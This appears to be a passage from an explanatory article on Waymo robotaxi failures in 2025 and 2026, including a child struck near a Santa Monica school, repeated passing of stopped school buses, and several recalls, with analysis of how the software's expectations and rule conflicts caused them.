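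Waymo calls such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is consistent with two collisions within minutes because all its cars ran the same software. Once the pickup was on the road, any Waymo car that came up behind it was likely to make the same mistake. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, so one driver's misjudgement is weak evidence of what the next will do. The shared software also made the repair quick, and Waymo had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

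### Santa Monica, January 2026: a child between waiting cars

Any car that passes a line of stationary vehicles at more than a crawl relies on nobody running out from between them. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car was passing such a line near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that five cars were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph. It collided with her about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

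A Waymo robotaxi hit a child outside an elementary school. The car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). She had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports one earlier case in federal records of a Waymo car making contact with a child.

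Waymo compared its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver and says this driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both brake at 7 m/s², the difference in impact speed means the modelled driver starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. Like other reference-driver models, this one tests the car's reactions but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed before it braked.

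If the car had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 16 mph.

The federal investigation is about this earlier choice. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school when children were arriving. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. (NHTSA has the girl running out from behind one of those double-parked vehicles, whereas the NTSB's later account describes a queue.)

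Perception seems to have worked here, and the car was below the posted limit where the collision happened. That leaves the software's expectation as a possible cause, but Waymo hasn't said what the software assumed about the waiting cars. The software may have treated a child running out as too unlikely to matter, or it may have allowed for one and accepted a low-speed collision. Neither Waymo's account nor the NTSB's preliminary findings mention a change to the software.

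### School buses, 2025 and 2026: two rules in conflict

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. In Texas, for example, other drivers must stop and stay stopped while it displays these signals. Waymo's cars were supposed to do this and also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

The two rules did not conflict until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), again written by the manufacturer, explains that after the release the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

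In temporal logic, the rules were roughly G(*signals* → *stopped*) and G(*impeding* → *moving*). A car cannot obey both when a bus is showing its signals and the car's software classifies it as impeding the bus. A new prediction method caused the failure by making *impeding* true in situations where it had previously been false, which required no change to either rule. An engineer who checked only the school bus rule would have found nothing wrong.

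Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Police and school authorities issued 12 citations that the company linked to the fault. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), none of the cases led to a collision, although a car in Austin, Texas, drove on while a student was crossing the street. By 17 November Waymo had updated the software to prioritize staying stopped for school buses, and in December it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles.

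The violations continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The updated rule could not stop the Waymo car from passing, because the car acted on a false answer about whether the rule applied. Its design depended on the remote assistant answering correctly, as Uber's had depended on the operator watching.

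In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. NHTSA is still investigating their causes, so it isn't clear whether the old conflict between rules remained after the update or whether wrong answers and other faults caused the incidents.

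### Los Angeles, July 2026: a car from the opposite lane

Drivers on a two-way street expect oncoming traffic to stay on its own side. Early on 26 July 2026, a car on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo robotaxi. The pedestrian was seriously injured and two people in the robotaxi reported injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, a summary of Waymo's report to NHTSA. The summary does not mention any braking or swerving by the robotaxi, or any change to its software afterwards.

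A more cautious assumption about oncoming drivers would have done little to prevent the crash. Suppose the other car crosses 3 m of road at a sideways speed of 3 m/s. The robotaxi then has one second to notice, predict where the other car will go and get clear of it. Stopping for every oncoming vehicle would not have helped, because the robotaxi would still have been in its lane when the car arrived. The only sure protection would be to avoid roads without a central barrier, which would rule out most city streets. Quick reactions might still reduce the harm in such a crash.

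### When the evidence does not identify the fault

Several other recalls in 2026 are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a badly ranked rule and the second a failure of perception, but the wording doesn't show which happened in any particular case.

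NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that slowed but did not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to drive through. Perception therefore worked at least in part. The software may have assumed that the water was shallow enough, or it may have rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous than continuing.

In late November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped when police officers signalled by hand. A car that drives off in front of an officer may have misread the gesture, or read it correctly and given it too little weight.

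Sometimes a false expectation causes a perception error. Volvo's system for detecting large animals used the ground as a reference to judge how far away an animal was. This worked for elk, but in 2017 the company acknowledged that the system misjudged the distance to kangaroos, because an animal in mid-hop appeared farther away than it was, then closer as it landed. Suppose a camera 1.4 m above the road sees a kangaroo 20 m ahead with its feet half a metre off the ground. If the software assumes that the feet are touching the road, it will place the animal 31 m ahead. The camera's image is correct, and the error comes entirely from an assumption that hardly anyone in Sweden would think to state. Volvo's engineers went to Australia to film kangaroos so they could correct the problem.

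### How typical are these cases?

A list of failures cannot show how often robotaxis fail. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figure as a 92% reduction in pedestrian crashes, which is the same ratio. BGR also cites a March 2025 Ars Technica analysis, which found that human drivers had caused the vast majority of the accidents Waymo reported, so in that respect the crash on Venice Boulevard was more typical than the one in Phoenix.

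Most reported collisions are also much milder than the worst of these cases. According to Waymo, 43% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. This figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and Waymo says nobody can yet reliably estimate the equivalent figure for human drivers.

Crash rates include only the false expectations that end in a crash. A robotaxi that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone does not raise the rate, even if a child was about to step out. The January case in Austin would not be counted.

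As with rare hard braking, a rare crash happens more often as the fleet grows. Mammoth Times' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that a crash like the one in October 2023, with a risk of serious injury, could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about three weeks and 100 million in just over seven months. Waymo reportedly plans to reach 20,000 vehicles, according to Claims Journal, and a fleet of that size would have such a crash once every 5 to 50 days.
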